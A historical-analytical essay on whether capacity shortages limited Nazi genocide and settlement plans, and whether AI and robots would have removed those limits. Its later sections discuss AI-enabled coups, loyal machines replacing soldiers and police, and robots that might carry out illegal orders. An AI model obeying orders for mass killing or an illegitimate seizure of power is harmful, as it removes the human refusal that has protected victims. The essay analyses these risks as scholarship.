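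In *Hitler's Empire* (2008), Mark Mazower stresses that Germany had conquered much more land than it could settle. Tooze takes the programme seriously because the SS had already ordered the first camps for its slave workers. Both judgements could be right, because the SS might have used forced labour to build roads, garrisons and some German towns while most of the countryside remained without Germans.

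Heinemann also argues that Generalplan Ost was a systematic scheme rather than an unrealistic utopia, and that its full implementation would have meant the murder of several million people. Meyer and his colleagues had a reason to say otherwise when they were tried in Nuremberg in 1947. They presented their work as pure research, and the American judges acquitted Meyer of everything except membership of the SS. Their motive makes their testimony unreliable, but it does not show that Germany could have found the settlers.

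Victory would most likely have allowed the regime to remove and kill many more people in Eastern Europe than it did, but not to settle the area as planned. The case for more deaths is stronger because further killing would have required only men, time and intentions that Hitler and Himmler had often expressed. Full settlement would have required millions of Germans to move to farms among people who had reason to hate them.

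No historian can reliably quantify either outcome. Nazi officials recorded what they wanted to do after a victory, but they produced five different versions of their plans in about three years. The result also depends on the kind of victory. If the Soviet government had collapsed in 1941 and Britain had made peace, Germany could have sent much of its army home. If Britain had fought on and the Soviet Union had kept its factories in the Urals, Germany would have needed a large army in the east and new forces in the west. It would then have held the land for longer but remained short of men.

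## How much manpower and record-keeping the killing needed

A shortage of police wrecked the settlement scheme at Zamość but did little to slow the murder of the Jews in the same part of Poland. In the second half of 1942 the Germans emptied hundreds of ghettos there while their army was fighting for Stalingrad. How much this weakens the capacity explanation depends on how many men, trains and records the killing took.

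### The hundred days of 1942

Operation Reinhard was the German code name for the murder of the Jews of occupied Poland between March 1942 and November 1943. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that the plan covered about two million people and that the operation's staff murdered about 1.7 million, in three killing centres and in mass shootings.

Historians had long known that most of these people died in 1942, but they usually gave the toll by year. In *Quantifying the Holocaust* (2019), the mathematician Lewi Stone worked out how it rose and fell within the year. The Germans had destroyed nearly all their records of the operation, so Stone used railway data that the historian Yitzhak Arad had compiled in the 1980s. The dataset covers 480 deportations from 393 towns and ghettos and gives the number of victims and the destination of each (Live Science, *1.32 Million Jews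 Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust*). Almost everyone the Germans sent to the three camps died there, so Stone could treat arrivals as deaths.

He counted 1.47 million deaths in the hundred days from 27 July to 4 November 1942, or about 14,700 a day. That is more than a quarter of all the Jews murdered in the war. About a million of them died in the three camps and 91,000 at Auschwitz, and the Germans shot some 301,000 others. The rate, about 450,000 a month, was one and a half times the average that Browning's percentages imply for the eleven months to February 1943.

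Browning told Live Science that the study was useful but pointed out that other researchers had already described how unevenly the killing proceeded. The Wire's *In New Holocaust Study, an Attempt to Quantify the Pace of Genocide* quotes another outside commentator, Bothe, who found the pace plausible given the destruction of the Warsaw ghetto that summer.

In *Quantifying the Holocaust*, published in The Conversation, Stone writes that the Germans emptied one zone after another and that the killing slowed at the end of the hundred days only because few Jews remained in the area. This is his most important finding for the capacity explanation because, if he is right, the Germans ran out of victims within reach before they ran out of men or trains.

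The dates alone do not prove this. By the autumn Himmler had agreed to keep some Jewish workers alive temporarily, which also reduced the number of deportations. From mid-December the railways suspended special trains for about a month because the army needed the track, and in January 1943 Himmler wrote to the transport ministry to ask for more trains. But the rate had already dropped in November.

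Events in 1944 support Stone's interpretation. *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide* (Tammes, 2022) uses Stone's figures to plot the share of the victims still alive in each month. The curve falls steeply in the summer and autumn of 1942, then stays fairly level until May and June 1944, when it falls steeply again as Germany deported the Jews of Hungary. Germany was much weaker by then, so if a lack of capacity had caused the slowdown of 1943, it is hard to see how the killing could have sped up so much a year later.

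Stone also found that his peak rate for 1942 was nearly twice the rate of the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which about 800,000 people died in roughly a hundred days. Tammes objects that a larger population can have more deaths a day simply because of its size, so he measures deaths against the number of people alive in each month. On that measure, the monthly death rate was 396 per 1,000 for Tutsi in Rwanda and 223 per 1,000 for Jews between August and October 1942. The true gap is wider, because Stone's data include only Jews who were eventually murdered.

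Rwanda was one of the poorest countries in the world and had no railway. Its identity cards stated each holder's ethnic group, which helped the killers at roadblocks. Very large numbers of ordinary people also took part. A government with few technical resources could therefore kill a larger share of its victims each month than Germany did at its fastest, if enough people joined in.

### The men and trains

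Few Germans worked in the three camps of Operation Reinhard. In an essay for EHRI, a European network for Holocaust research, Arad puts the German staff of each camp at 20 to 35 men, with 90 to 130 auxiliary guards, most of them Ukrainians recruited from among Soviet prisoners of war. The Germans also forced 700 to 1,000 Jewish prisoners in each camp to work. The Jewish Museum in Prague's *Operations Reinhard and Erntefest* gives 20 to 40 SS staff per camp. Even on the higher figures, the camps together had about 120 Germans and 390 auxiliaries, equal to about half of one per cent of the 105,000 men who policed the rear of the army in the Soviet Union.

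The deportation trains made up a tiny share of German rail traffic. A review in Times Higher Education reports the historian Peter Hayes's estimate that the genocide used only two trains a day at its height, when the German railways ran 30,000. Stone's figure of a million people in a hundred days works out to 10,000 people a day. EHRI's *Deutsche Reichsbahn* states that a deportation train carried 2,000 people at first and up to 5,000 later in the war, so moving that many would have taken roughly two to five trains a day. Hayes's estimate may therefore be a little low for the peak, but even five trains were fewer than two in every 10,000.

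The figures for trains suggest that the Holocaust diverted few resources from the German war effort. They also explain why Germany could go on deporting people while it was losing the war. Many writers have assumed that the Holocaust took resources Germany badly needed at the front, but the military historian Robert Citino, writing for HistoryNet, calls this a truism that few studies had tried to prove.

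But the camp staffs were only a small part of the manpower. Other men rounded up the victims and guarded the trains, and officials in many offices arranged the journeys. Yad Vashem's *Deportation of the Jews during the Holocaust* lists the railways, the security police, government ministries and town administrations among those involved. *German Railroads, Jewish Souls* (Browning, Hayes and Hilberg, 2019) examines how the railway bureaucracy took part. Most of these people kept their ordinary jobs and spent only some of their time on deportations, so the regime did not have to recruit many new staff.

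The number of men needed also depended on what the victims knew. Arad writes that at first most people in the ghettos did not know, or could not believe, where the trains were going. As the truth spread, tens of thousands hid or fled to the forests, and the Germans needed larger forces and more violence to clear the ghettos. According to the Jewish Museum in Prague, almost 3,000 SS men and police took part in the Lublin shootings of November 1943. The Germans sent so many because they expected the prisoners to resist.

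### How few men refused

A regime could also run short of people willing to kill. Browning examined this in *Ordinary Men* (1992), a study of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of fewer than 500 mostly middle-aged men from the Hamburg area. He relied on statements that German prosecutors took from 210 of them in the 1960s.

Before the battalion's first massacre, at Józefów on 13 July 1942, its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told the older men that they could ask for other duties. About a dozen did so. Others dropped out after the shooting began, and Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to shoot avoided it. The rest kept shooting, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. By the end of 1943 it had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced 45,000 more onto trains to Treblinka. Browning knew of no case in which a German was severely punished for refusing to kill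 unarmed civilians.

The statements are imperfect evidence because a man could help himself by claiming that he had refused, but he incriminated his comrades if he admitted that refusal was possible. Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same statements in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and agrees with Browning that few men refused. Goldhagen thought the men killed because they hated Jews, while Browning gave more weight to conformity and deference to authority.

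Even if one man in five refused, a commander could replace them with men from a neighbouring company. Refusals by individual policemen therefore did not limit the number of deaths, though they mattered to the men and sometimes to the people they spared. The refusals that saved large numbers of people came from governments, as in Bulgaria and Romania, because a government could withhold its whole police force at once.

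### Borrowed police in Hungary

Germany occupied Hungary on 19 March 1944. Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations from across Europe, arrived in Budapest with a staff of fewer than 200, including drivers and guards. About 750,000 Jews lived in the country, and his men could not have rounded up even those in the capital.

Hungarian officials and police did most of the work. A new government, acceptable to Germany, ordered Jews to wear a star, and officials told Jewish communities to hand over lists of their members. From April the gendarmerie, a rural police force of about 20,000 men, drove Jews from villages and towns into ghettos and then onto trains. Between 15 May and 9 July it deported about 437,000 people, almost all of them to Auschwitz. That was more than 2,000 people for each member of Eichmann's staff. The deportations averaged about 7,800 people a day and needed some 147 trains,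 fewer than three a day.

In early July Hungary's regent, Miklós Horthy, ordered a halt to the deportations. Foreign governments and the Pope had appealed to him, the Allies had landed in Normandy, and he feared a coup by some of his own officials. About 200,000 Jews were still in Budapest. Eichmann still sent off a few smaller transports, but he could not deport all the city's Jews without the gendarmes. In October Germany helped the Arrow Cross, a fascist party, seize power, and the murders and deportations resumed. More than 100,000 Jews were still alive in Budapest when the Red Army took the city early in 1945.

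Hungary shows that Germany needed very little capacity of its own where another state supplied the police, the officials and much of the transport, and how quickly the killing could stall when that state withdrew its help. The occupation gave Germany access to Hungarian police, and the approach of defeat made Horthy less willing to lend them. Capacity and the course of the war are hard to separate here, but a shortage of German staff was clearly not what limited the killing.

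### Did punched cards raise the toll?

The closest historical precedent for claims about AI is the punched card. Each card stored facts about a person as a pattern of holes, and a machine could count or sort thousands of cards by religion, nationality or occupation. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that IBM and its German subsidiary, Dehomag, supplied Nazi Germany with machines that helped it identify Jews, manage rail traffic and run the concentration camps. He wrote that Dehomag worked on the German census of 1933 and that IBM subsidiaries supplied equipment for censuses in occupied countries. He also claimed that the camps could not have handled so many prisoners without the machines.

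IBM replied that most of its records from the period were lost and that Black had not proved that the company enabled the Holocaust. Reviewers were divided. The historian Saul Friedländer found Black's account of the company's pursuit of profit convincing. Richard Bernstein, in the New York Times, called the case heavily documented but thought Black had not shown that IBM bore "some unique or decisive responsibility".

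Much of this dispute concerns IBM's guilt, but a company can be guilty of helping a murderous regime even if the regime would have killed just as many people without it. To show that IBM's machines raised the death toll, Black would need evidence that clerks using ordinary card indexes could not have done the same work in time.

The Germans killed Jews fastest in Poland, where they recorded the least about each victim. Many transports from France and the Netherlands listed Jews by name, in contrast to those from Poland, according to Holocaust Denial on Trial, a website that answers deniers' arguments. The Germans had already forced most Polish Jews into ghettos, so they needed to know how many people a ghetto held, but seldom who they were.

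Punched-card machines probably mattered more for managing forced labour than for killing. SS offices used them to keep track of concentration camp prisoners and their skills. But most of the Jews whom the SS murdered at Auschwitz died soon after they arrived and never appeared in the camp's registers.

In western Europe, where Jews lived among the rest of the population, lists of names and addresses were more useful. Edwin Black compares the Netherlands, which had thorough registration, with France. In his account, René Carmille, who ran the French national statistics service, kept it from tabulating information about Jews. Historians dispute how deliberate this was. A much smaller share of Jews from France died than of Jews from the Netherlands, and Black attributes the difference partly to the records.

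### Registers in the Netherlands, Belgium and France

*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) gives the figures for this comparison. The numbers of deaths in the table are calculated from its percentages.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Survived | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Deaths | About 102,000 | About 26,000 | About 80,000 |
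| German administration | Civilian, with strong SS and party influence | Military | Military |
| Population registers | Almost complete | Less efficient | Less efficient |

The Dutch historian Hans Blom considered the registers and the Netherlands' hard-to-forge identity cards especially important, but he and others named many other differences. The Netherlands had few forests to hide in, and its neighbours were Germany and occupied Belgium. German officials in the Netherlands were unusually united in persecuting Jews, while the German army in Belgium and France was less willing to help. The Vichy government handed over foreign Jews but resisted the deportation of French-born Jews. In Belgium, Jewish organisations and the resistance helped people to hide earlier than in the Netherlands.

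Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes tried to separate these causes by comparing places within the Netherlands. They matched lists of Jews that town halls had compiled in 1941 and 1942 against a memorial book of the dead, and calculated survival rates for 306 municipalities with 126,619 Jewish inhabitants. Among the provinces, 20 per cent survived in Drenthe and 51 per cent in Utrecht. Among the towns, 12 per cent survived in Winschoten, 25 per cent in Amsterdam and 52 per cent in Enschede. NL Times reports that later researchers found 111 survivors among 1,142 Jews in five municipalities in Groningen, a rate below 10 per cent.

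The authorities registered Jews in the same way throughout the Netherlands, so registration cannot explain why a Jew in Enschede was twice as likely to survive as one in Amsterdam. Croes goes too far in concluding that the almost complete registers cannot explain the low national survival rate either, because a cause that affected every town equally could have lowered survival across the country without producing local differences. Zeeland had the highest survival rate of any province, at 56 per cent, but even this was below the average for Belgium and well below that for France.

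Survival rates also varied within Belgium. About 65 per cent of Jews survived in Liège but only 35 per cent in Antwerp, which was lower than in several Dutch provinces. A very high death rate evidently did not require an efficient national register.

Croes puts more weight on the hunt for Jews in hiding. He estimates that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 hidden Jews in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium, although similar numbers had gone into hiding. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis working for bounties arrested about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding. Survival was also lower in towns where more of the local police were pro-German. But Croes also found that the districts where the German security police hunted hardest did not have the lowest survival rates, perhaps because the police concentrated on places where the ordinary deportations had taken fewer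 people.

The Paris police had an extensive card index of Jews that clerks had compiled by hand. For the mass round-up of July 1942, the police set out with about 27,000 cards and arrested about 13,000 people. Many of the others had heard warnings and left the addresses on their cards, and the index did not show where they had gone.

### What the comparison can show about information technology

The Netherlands differed from Belgium and France in too many ways for a comparison to show how much the registers mattered, but the comparison does give an upper limit on their effect. If Dutch Jews had survived at the Belgian rate, about 46,000 more would have lived, and at the French rate about 67,000 more. Even if the registers accounted for the entire difference, which is very unlikely, they would explain about 1 per cent of the six million deaths in the Holocaust, though the effect on the Jews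 of the Netherlands would still have been enormous.

This limit applies only to the difference between better and worse registers. Belgium and France also registered Jews, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without any records. It also does not cover Germany, where officials had years to establish who counted as a Jew.

The Dutch case also shows how little equipment a register required. In early 1941 about 160,000 people with at least one Jewish grandparent reported to the authorities, and hardly anyone refused. According to Croes, the state inspectorate then made a card index in duplicate with help from 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans controlled the Jewish population. The work took several months, and the German security police grew impatient and ordered the municipalities to send their own lists.

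Faster machines could have shortened those months without bringing the deaths forward, because the authorities had already had the information for some time when the deportations to the killing centres began in July 1942. The deportations did not need much transport either. *Surviving the Holocaust*, a study of Amsterdam's Jews, counts 103 deportation trains from the Dutch transit camp at Westerbork over more than two years.

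The registers probably helped mainly by making evasion harder. From September 1942, about half of the Amsterdam Jews whom the Germans summoned for deportation failed to appear, so the police went to their homes. Anyone who moved to another address needed false papers and someone willing to risk sheltering them. Better information could help the police find people at home or in hiding, but only if they had men to make the arrests and if neighbours or informers gave people away.

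### Why whole nations were harder to remove

The murder of the Jews required less capacity than the other plans partly because the Jews were a minority. In central Poland the Germans could use Polish and Ukrainian police against them, and many of the Jews' neighbours were hostile or too frightened to help. In Hungary the Germans had the help of almost the entire police force. They could not count on the same help against the majority of a population. When the Germans were expelling Poles at Zamość, Major Schwieger found the Polish police unreliable.

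Confining the victims beforehand also made them much easier to kill, as it had in the prisoner-of-war camps. By 1942 most Polish Jews lived in ghettos, often near a railway, and the Germans could proceed one town at a time. To apply the Hunger Plan or Generalplan Ost to everyone it covered, they would first have had to confine tens of millions of people.

The murder of the Jews also left the regime with less to organise afterwards than Generalplan Ost would have. The regime did not have to find the victims a destination, feed them for years or replace them with millions of settlers. Under Generalplan Ost, SS examiners were also to decide which Slavs could become German. Examining 45 million people over 30 years would have meant processing about 4,000 a day, and each decision would have needed a record that lasted a generation. Better record-keeping would have helped more with that task than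 with the killing in Poland, but it would not have supplied the settlers the plan needed.

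## Whether AI would have supplied what the plans lacked

Punched-card machines could sort records of people, but the police still had to arrest them. Several recent writers argue that advanced AI will do much more, because it could replace the police, soldiers and officials that governments have always needed for mass killing. They are writing about the future, but their argument also raises the question of whether such AI would have let Nazi Germany complete its unfinished plans.

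### Rulers who need no helpers

The most detailed version of the substitution argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers to bear arms, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to produce what the state needs. Any of these groups can refuse to cooperate, which limits what a ruler can do. A ruler who replaced them all with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their support, and strikes would no longer constrain him because machines could do the work.

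Davidson and his co-authors focus mainly on how a small group might seize power, and mention atrocities only as a possible consequence. They assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as military planning and public administration, and that can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. They wrote in April 2025 that this would require AI far more advanced than any that existed then.

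Others apply similar reasoning to states in general. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve human interests largely because they depend on human participation, and that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), von Knebel argues that rulers extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies and educated workers, so automation could weaken ordinary citizens' position by reducing both needs.

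In a passage from *The Adolescence of Technology* quoted by the medical historian Mike Magee, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have "limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He expects autocracies that use AI to have no such limits.

*Populectomy.ai*, an essay by YonatanK, a pseudonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, argues that large societies exist because killing many people requires many willing helpers, who do not want to be killed themselves. This makes cooperation a better choice than killing. He expects mass society to end once a few people can kill their rivals without human allies.

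In the past, a small group could do little harm unless it controlled a state. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, argues that powerful technology can "decouple capacity for harm from state control", so that a few fanatics with an obedient, superintelligent AI could cause enormous harm without controlling a state.

The Nazi case supports some of these claims better than others. Germany and the Soviet Union both depended heavily on mass armies and industrial workers, yet killed millions of people. A ruler's dependence on people protects those he depends on, but gives much less protection to a minority whom his soldiers and officials are willing to kill. The Nazi case also gives little support to Amodei's point about human limits, since few of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 refused to shoot and their commanders could easily replace those who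 did.

### The nearest historical comparisons

None of these writers asks whether AI would have let Germany complete its plans, and no published work appears to address the question. The historical version of the argument is therefore reconstructed from claims about the future.

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz have compared autonomous weapons with earlier systematic killing, including the Nazi classification of people. According to a summary by Utrecht University, they argue that AI-driven killing dehumanises the victims and the people who carry it out, and makes those people feel less responsible. If so, AI could both replace people who kill and make others more willing to take part. But Renic and Schwarz write about the morality of such weapons and do not estimate how many more people the Nazis might have killed with them.

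Varajidás (2025), in *The Great Terror on steroids*, comes closer, although his subject is Stalin. He imagines that the Soviet political police had an AI tool for their campaign against supposed Trotskyists in the Communist Party, which began in 1936. The tool, modelled on present-day predictive policing, compares a member's biography with those of communists who had been loyal or disloyal in earlier crises, and labels the member trustworthy or untrustworthy. Varajidás changes nothing else about the period, and does not even add the technology that Soviet engineers would have needed to develop the tool.

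Varajidás concludes that with the tool, the police could have screened far more people but would probably have inflicted less terror. In the real purge, brutal interrogations led to further arrests. The police could have skipped most interrogations with the tool, but they would still have arrested many innocent people because nobody could have checked the predictions. He also suspects that Stalin would have preferred the purge as it was, because it forced Party members to watch one another and made survivors feel complicit in his crimes.

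This is speculation about a single campaign, and the tool he imagines is much less powerful than the AI that Forethought describes. But it suggests that a dictator may want human helpers even when machines could do their work. The same may have been true of Nazi leaders. Some historians read Himmler's speech at Posen as an attempt to make his listeners share responsibility for the murder of the Jews, and so tie them to the regime as the war turned against it.

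### What would have to be true

The claim that AI would have let the plans of the 1940s succeed is different from the claim that it would let a future regime succeed. Even if AI might have done little for Germany while it was losing the war, it might do a great deal for a government that is secure in its own territory.

The historical claim depends on four premises:

- Germany would have continued to pursue the plan.
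- Capacity was the binding limit.
- AI can supply the kind of capacity that was missing.
- Nothing else would have changed.

Germany would certainly have kept murdering Jews. It would probably have continued with Generalplan Ost, which Himmler still supported in October 1943. Its commitment to the Hunger Plan is less certain, because some officials wanted city residents to work.

Administrative capacity was a binding limit on the Hunger Plan in the occupied cities and, along with time, on Generalplan Ost. But the Jews of England, Sweden and some other countries were saved because Germany never controlled those countries, not because it lacked capacity. Using AI to kill faster would have made no difference to them unless AI had also changed the course of the war.

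The last premise is the hardest to satisfy. If Germany had received only software, as in Varajidás's thought experiment, the rest of history could have stayed much the same, but the software would have supplied little of what Germany lacked. If Germany had been able to build millions of robots, it would have had a different economy and perhaps no shortage of food or workers. Its enemies might also have had the technology. A scenario that gives Germany more AI therefore has less to do with the plans of 1941 and 1942.

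### The shortages one by one

The table assumes that the software is at least as good as a competent official and that the robots can do most manual work.

| Shortage | What software could do | What robots could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Most of the office work | Very little | Information about people whom nobody had registered |
| Guards and troops | Some planning and surveillance | Replace many of the men | Factories, materials and energy to make and run the robots |
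| Trains | Better timetables | Build and repair track | Steel and coal, and somewhere to send the deportees |
| Food | Better forecasts and distribution | Farm work | Fertiliser, good weather and time for crops to grow |
| Settlers | Find and sort applicants | Much of the work on the farms | German families willing to move |

AI could most easily have replaced clerks, but a lack of clerks rarely stopped the Germans. They murdered most of Poland's Jews without recording much about each victim. Software would have been more useful for the racial examinations that Generalplan Ost required. But faster examinations would not have found more people whom the SS considered suitable to become German, and at Zamość its examiners found only about 600 among some 50,000 deportees.

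Software also needs information. German officials knew little about individual people in Ukrainian villages, and there were no phone or card payment records to draw on. Better software for searching records would have been of little use until the occupiers had registered the villagers.

The shortage of guards best supports the historical claim, but only if we imagine Germany with robots as well as software. Software could have helped officials decide where to send the few men they had, but Germany would still have needed guards or robots to stop hungry townspeople from walking to the nearest village to trade a coat for flour.

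With enough robots, the Germans might have confined people to the cities as they confined prisoners to the camps. About 850,000 people lived in Kiev and Kharkov under German occupation. About 60 per cent of the Soviet prisoners captured in 1941 died, and at that rate the two cities would have lost roughly half a million people. The actual death toll was at most 80,000 in Kharkov and probably tens of thousands in Kiev. The estimate is probably too high, since most townspeople were healthier than the prisoners. Even so, AI combined with robots could have led to hundreds of thousands more deaths in these two cities alone, though that is still a small fraction of the number Backe expected to starve.

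Better timetables might have moved some trains faster, but they would not have converted Soviet track to the German gauge. Robots could have laid track if Germany had the steel. The murder of the Jews needed only a few trains a day, so extra trains would have mattered mainly for Generalplan Ost. The SS would still have needed somewhere to send the deportees, and Hans Frank, who objected to receiving them, would have had more reason to object if they had arrived faster.

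Even if robots had allowed the SS to remove people ten times as fast as it did in western Poland between 1939 and 1941, it would have removed only about 9.6 million people in the three years or so that Germany held much of the territory. That is less than a third of the lowest total in the drafts, 31 million. To remove all 31 million in that time, the SS would have had to work more than 30 times as fast as it did in western Poland.

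AI would have helped least with the shortage of settlers, because the planners wanted German families on the land and robots could not have replaced them. Robots could have done the work of the German farm labourers for whom the planners had set aside land, so the region could have needed fewer settlers. But it would then have had fewer Germans, and Himmler wanted a large German population.

### Police borrowed from other governments

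The Germans also lacked the cooperation of some allied governments. The substitution argument fits the history of these governments better than that of individual policemen. If Germany had had robots to replace the Hungarian gendarmes in July 1944, the regent's decision to withdraw them would have protected far fewer people.

Adding up the Jews who survived where governments refused or withdrew their help gives a rough upper limit for this effect. Antonescu halted the deportation of nearly 300,000 people from Romania, Bulgaria kept almost all of the 48,000 Jews within its old borders, and more than 100,000 Jews were still alive in Budapest when the Red Army arrived. The total is about 450,000 people. To deport them all, Germany would have had to send its machines into Romania and Bulgaria against the wishes of governments whose armies and oil it needed, and it might have decided that this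 was not worth the risk.

### What AI can now do for a state

Governments already use AI to watch people. Varajidás reviews research on how the Chinese authorities combine data from cameras, biometric scanners, private messages and payment records. According to this research, some of the most intrusive surveillance is in Xinjiang, in the north-west. He notes that officials, vigilantes and minders also collect information for these systems.

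Such technology can increase a state's need for police, as it did in Xinjiang, by giving them more people to question and detain. In a bulletin from June 2017, later leaked to journalists, officials reported that their data system had picked out 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in a single week. They sent 15,683 of them to camps. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the authorities had advertised about 90,000 police and security jobs in the year to July 2017. Newer systems could probably do more of the data review, but people would still have to make the arrests.

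Governments now detect and punish only some breaches of the law, because officials have limited time and attention. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes how AI agents, working faster and on a larger scale, could discover even minor offences. It warns that this could make unjust laws impossible to resist, for instance if AI agents policed online conversations. This forecast is most plausible for offences that leave a digital record.

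Military AI bears more directly on the shortage of guards and troops. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military leaders to replace human operators with AI systems because these are faster and may be cheaper. It suggests that countries should want their enemies to keep humans in control of their weapons, since fully autonomous systems might pursue military goals without compassion. The paper also raises the question of whether a weapon system can allow the kind of disobedience a soldier is capable of.

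According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's essay names four technologies that autocracies could use against their own people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice. Only the weapons would replace people who use force. The other three would help a government watch, persuade and plan, tasks that were seldom the hardest for the Germans in the occupied East.

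Robots are further behind than software. Forethought cites a 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. At that price, a government could afford many more robot guards than human ones. But the estimate doesn't cover how well the robots would do the job, and Forethought accepts that matching people at all tasks would take significant technical progress. Software has improved quickly since then, so that caveat now applies more to guards and labourers than to office workers.

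### Whether the regime would still have wanted to starve the cities

If AI had solved the food and railway problems that led to the Hunger Plan, it would have removed much of the reason for the plan.

However, the effect would have depended on when Germany acquired the technology. In 1941 German farms were short of labour, which robots could have supplied, and of nitrogen fertiliser, partly because explosives factories needed the nitrogen. AI could not have improved that summer's harvest by planning alone, and improved crops take years to develop. If Germany had acquired the technology just before the invasion, it could have used robots to guard cities well before it could have grown enough extra food to make Backe's plan unnecessary. With ten years to prepare, it might have avoided the food shortage that the plan was meant to solve.

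Plentiful food would not have protected Germany's Jews, whom the regime murdered even without a food shortage, or the people whose land it wanted for settlers. If Germany had been able to feed itself more easily, it might even have had less use for Soviet farmers and their grain, and so fewer reasons to leave the farmers where they were.

### Machine labour and the people it would replace

Machine labour would probably have made the plans deadlier. If robots had worked in the mines and arms factories, Hitler would not have needed the labour of Soviet prisoners and would have had less reason to feed them. The same applies to the Soviet civilians whom Germany later used as workers.

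The effect on Generalplan Ost could have been greater. With robots to do the work, Konrad Meyer would have had less reason to drop mass deportation from his draft of June 1942. Snyder, quoted in Econlib (2010), describes the planned empire as based on "exterminatory colonialism and slave labor". Robots would have made the slave labour unnecessary, including on the SS's building projects, so the regime could have exterminated the workers.

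They would have made less difference to the Jews, because the regime killed Jewish workers even when it badly needed them.

The regime had already murdered people in Germany whom it considered useless. Between January 1940 and August 1941 it gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and other institutions in the T4 programme. The doctors who selected them looked closely at whether a patient could work. This supports the fear that people are in greater danger once a state has no use for them, at least when its leaders already despise them.

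Hitler's order to halt that programme's gassings in August 1941 also supports Forethought's argument. It came three weeks after Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the murders from the pulpit. Hitler needed the support of Catholic soldiers and workers in the war against the Soviet Union, whereas a ruler with an army of robots could have ignored them. Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered, since the programme had also reached its original target. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients by other means until 1945.

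YonatanK (2025), in *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, tries to draw attention to the danger to people whose labour has lost its value. By asymmetric AI risk he means that a few people who control an obedient AI might use it to kill everyone else. One reader replied with a scenario in which machines do everything from mining to building more machines. Their owners no longer need workers, come to see the unemployed majority as a waste of resources and a threat, and decide to get rid of them. The reader thought this required only specialised machines, not superintelligence, but expected competition between rival elites to make it less likely.

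*Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, another forum post, argues that competition would drive states to kill their own populations. In this argument, a state that did so could use the resources that people now consume, and would then overrun states that had not. Other states would have to do the same or be conquered.

Both arguments show why a population could lose an important protection, but they are less convincing about why anyone would want to kill that population. Rich states already support many people who do not work, including pensioners and people with severe disabilities. These people have votes or working relatives, so their safety does not prove that a government that needed no one would look after them. But Germany's murder of skilled Jewish workers suggests that ideology matters more than economic calculation.

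Mitchell Porter, also replying to YonatanK, thought that leaders of great powers would sooner disarm their rivals than exterminate them. He considered a war or genocide carried out with AI more likely than an attempt by a small group to kill the rest of humanity. The first scenario is closer to the Nazi plans, in which a government wanted to remove particular peoples and keep its own.

### A future regime

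The claim about the future avoids several problems with the historical one. Germany had to conquer the territory where most of its intended victims lived, and it lost that territory within a few years. A government that wants to kill a minority within its own borders does not have to win a war first, and it may already have detailed records of everyone who lives there.

A secure government might have to worry mainly about its own population. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide had to persuade or force ordinary people to take part, but a government with machines might not have to, and could attack a group that its citizens wanted to protect. It could even attack a majority, which the Germans could not use Polish police to do in Poland.

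Davidson and his co-authors also think that AI could keep a ruler in power indefinitely, because he would no longer need allies who might overthrow him. Even a slow programme like Generalplan Ost could then continue for decades, unless another state intervened.

But greater capacity is dangerous only if someone intends to use it for mass killing. Althaus and his co-authors attribute 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors and 60 per cent to totalitarian regimes, with large overlap, though they stress that many of their classifications are debatable. They also estimate that the three authoritarian governments they consider clearly fanatical today rule about 2 per cent of the world's people and control 0.5 per cent of its economic output. The danger depends heavily on whether fanatics gain control of advanced AI, or of a state that has it.

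The machines would also have to obey. Forethought does not assume that they will be loyal to a ruler by default, because many people will want military and government systems to follow the law. But it describes a possible crisis in which an army hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders.

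Some developers try to make their systems refuse. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic's written principles for its AI system, Claude, compare it to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tell it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. The University of Oxford (2026) quotes a rule against helping anyone to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control". It also quotes a rule protecting "the vast majority of humanity", but a genocide against a single people would fall outside that rule's literal wording, so Claude would have to refuse based on its other principles.

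Refusal by an AI system could matter more than refusal by one policeman, because if a government ran its whole police force on copies of one model, every unit might refuse an order at once. That would be more like Hungary's withdrawal of its gendarmes than the refusal of the dozen men who stepped aside at Józefów. But a government that controlled the model's training could try to train it to obey.

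*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A state can frighten or imprison an official who disobeys, but an AI agent does not fear prison, and its apparent loyalty is not loyalty in the human sense. Automation would also leave the state with more unemployed and discontented citizens. Both points give a dictator good reason to be cautious about handing his police force to machines. If he did so anyway and the machines obeyed, the unemployed would be less of a threat to him, but he would also have less reason to keep them alive.

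## Whether AI would have prevented the defeat

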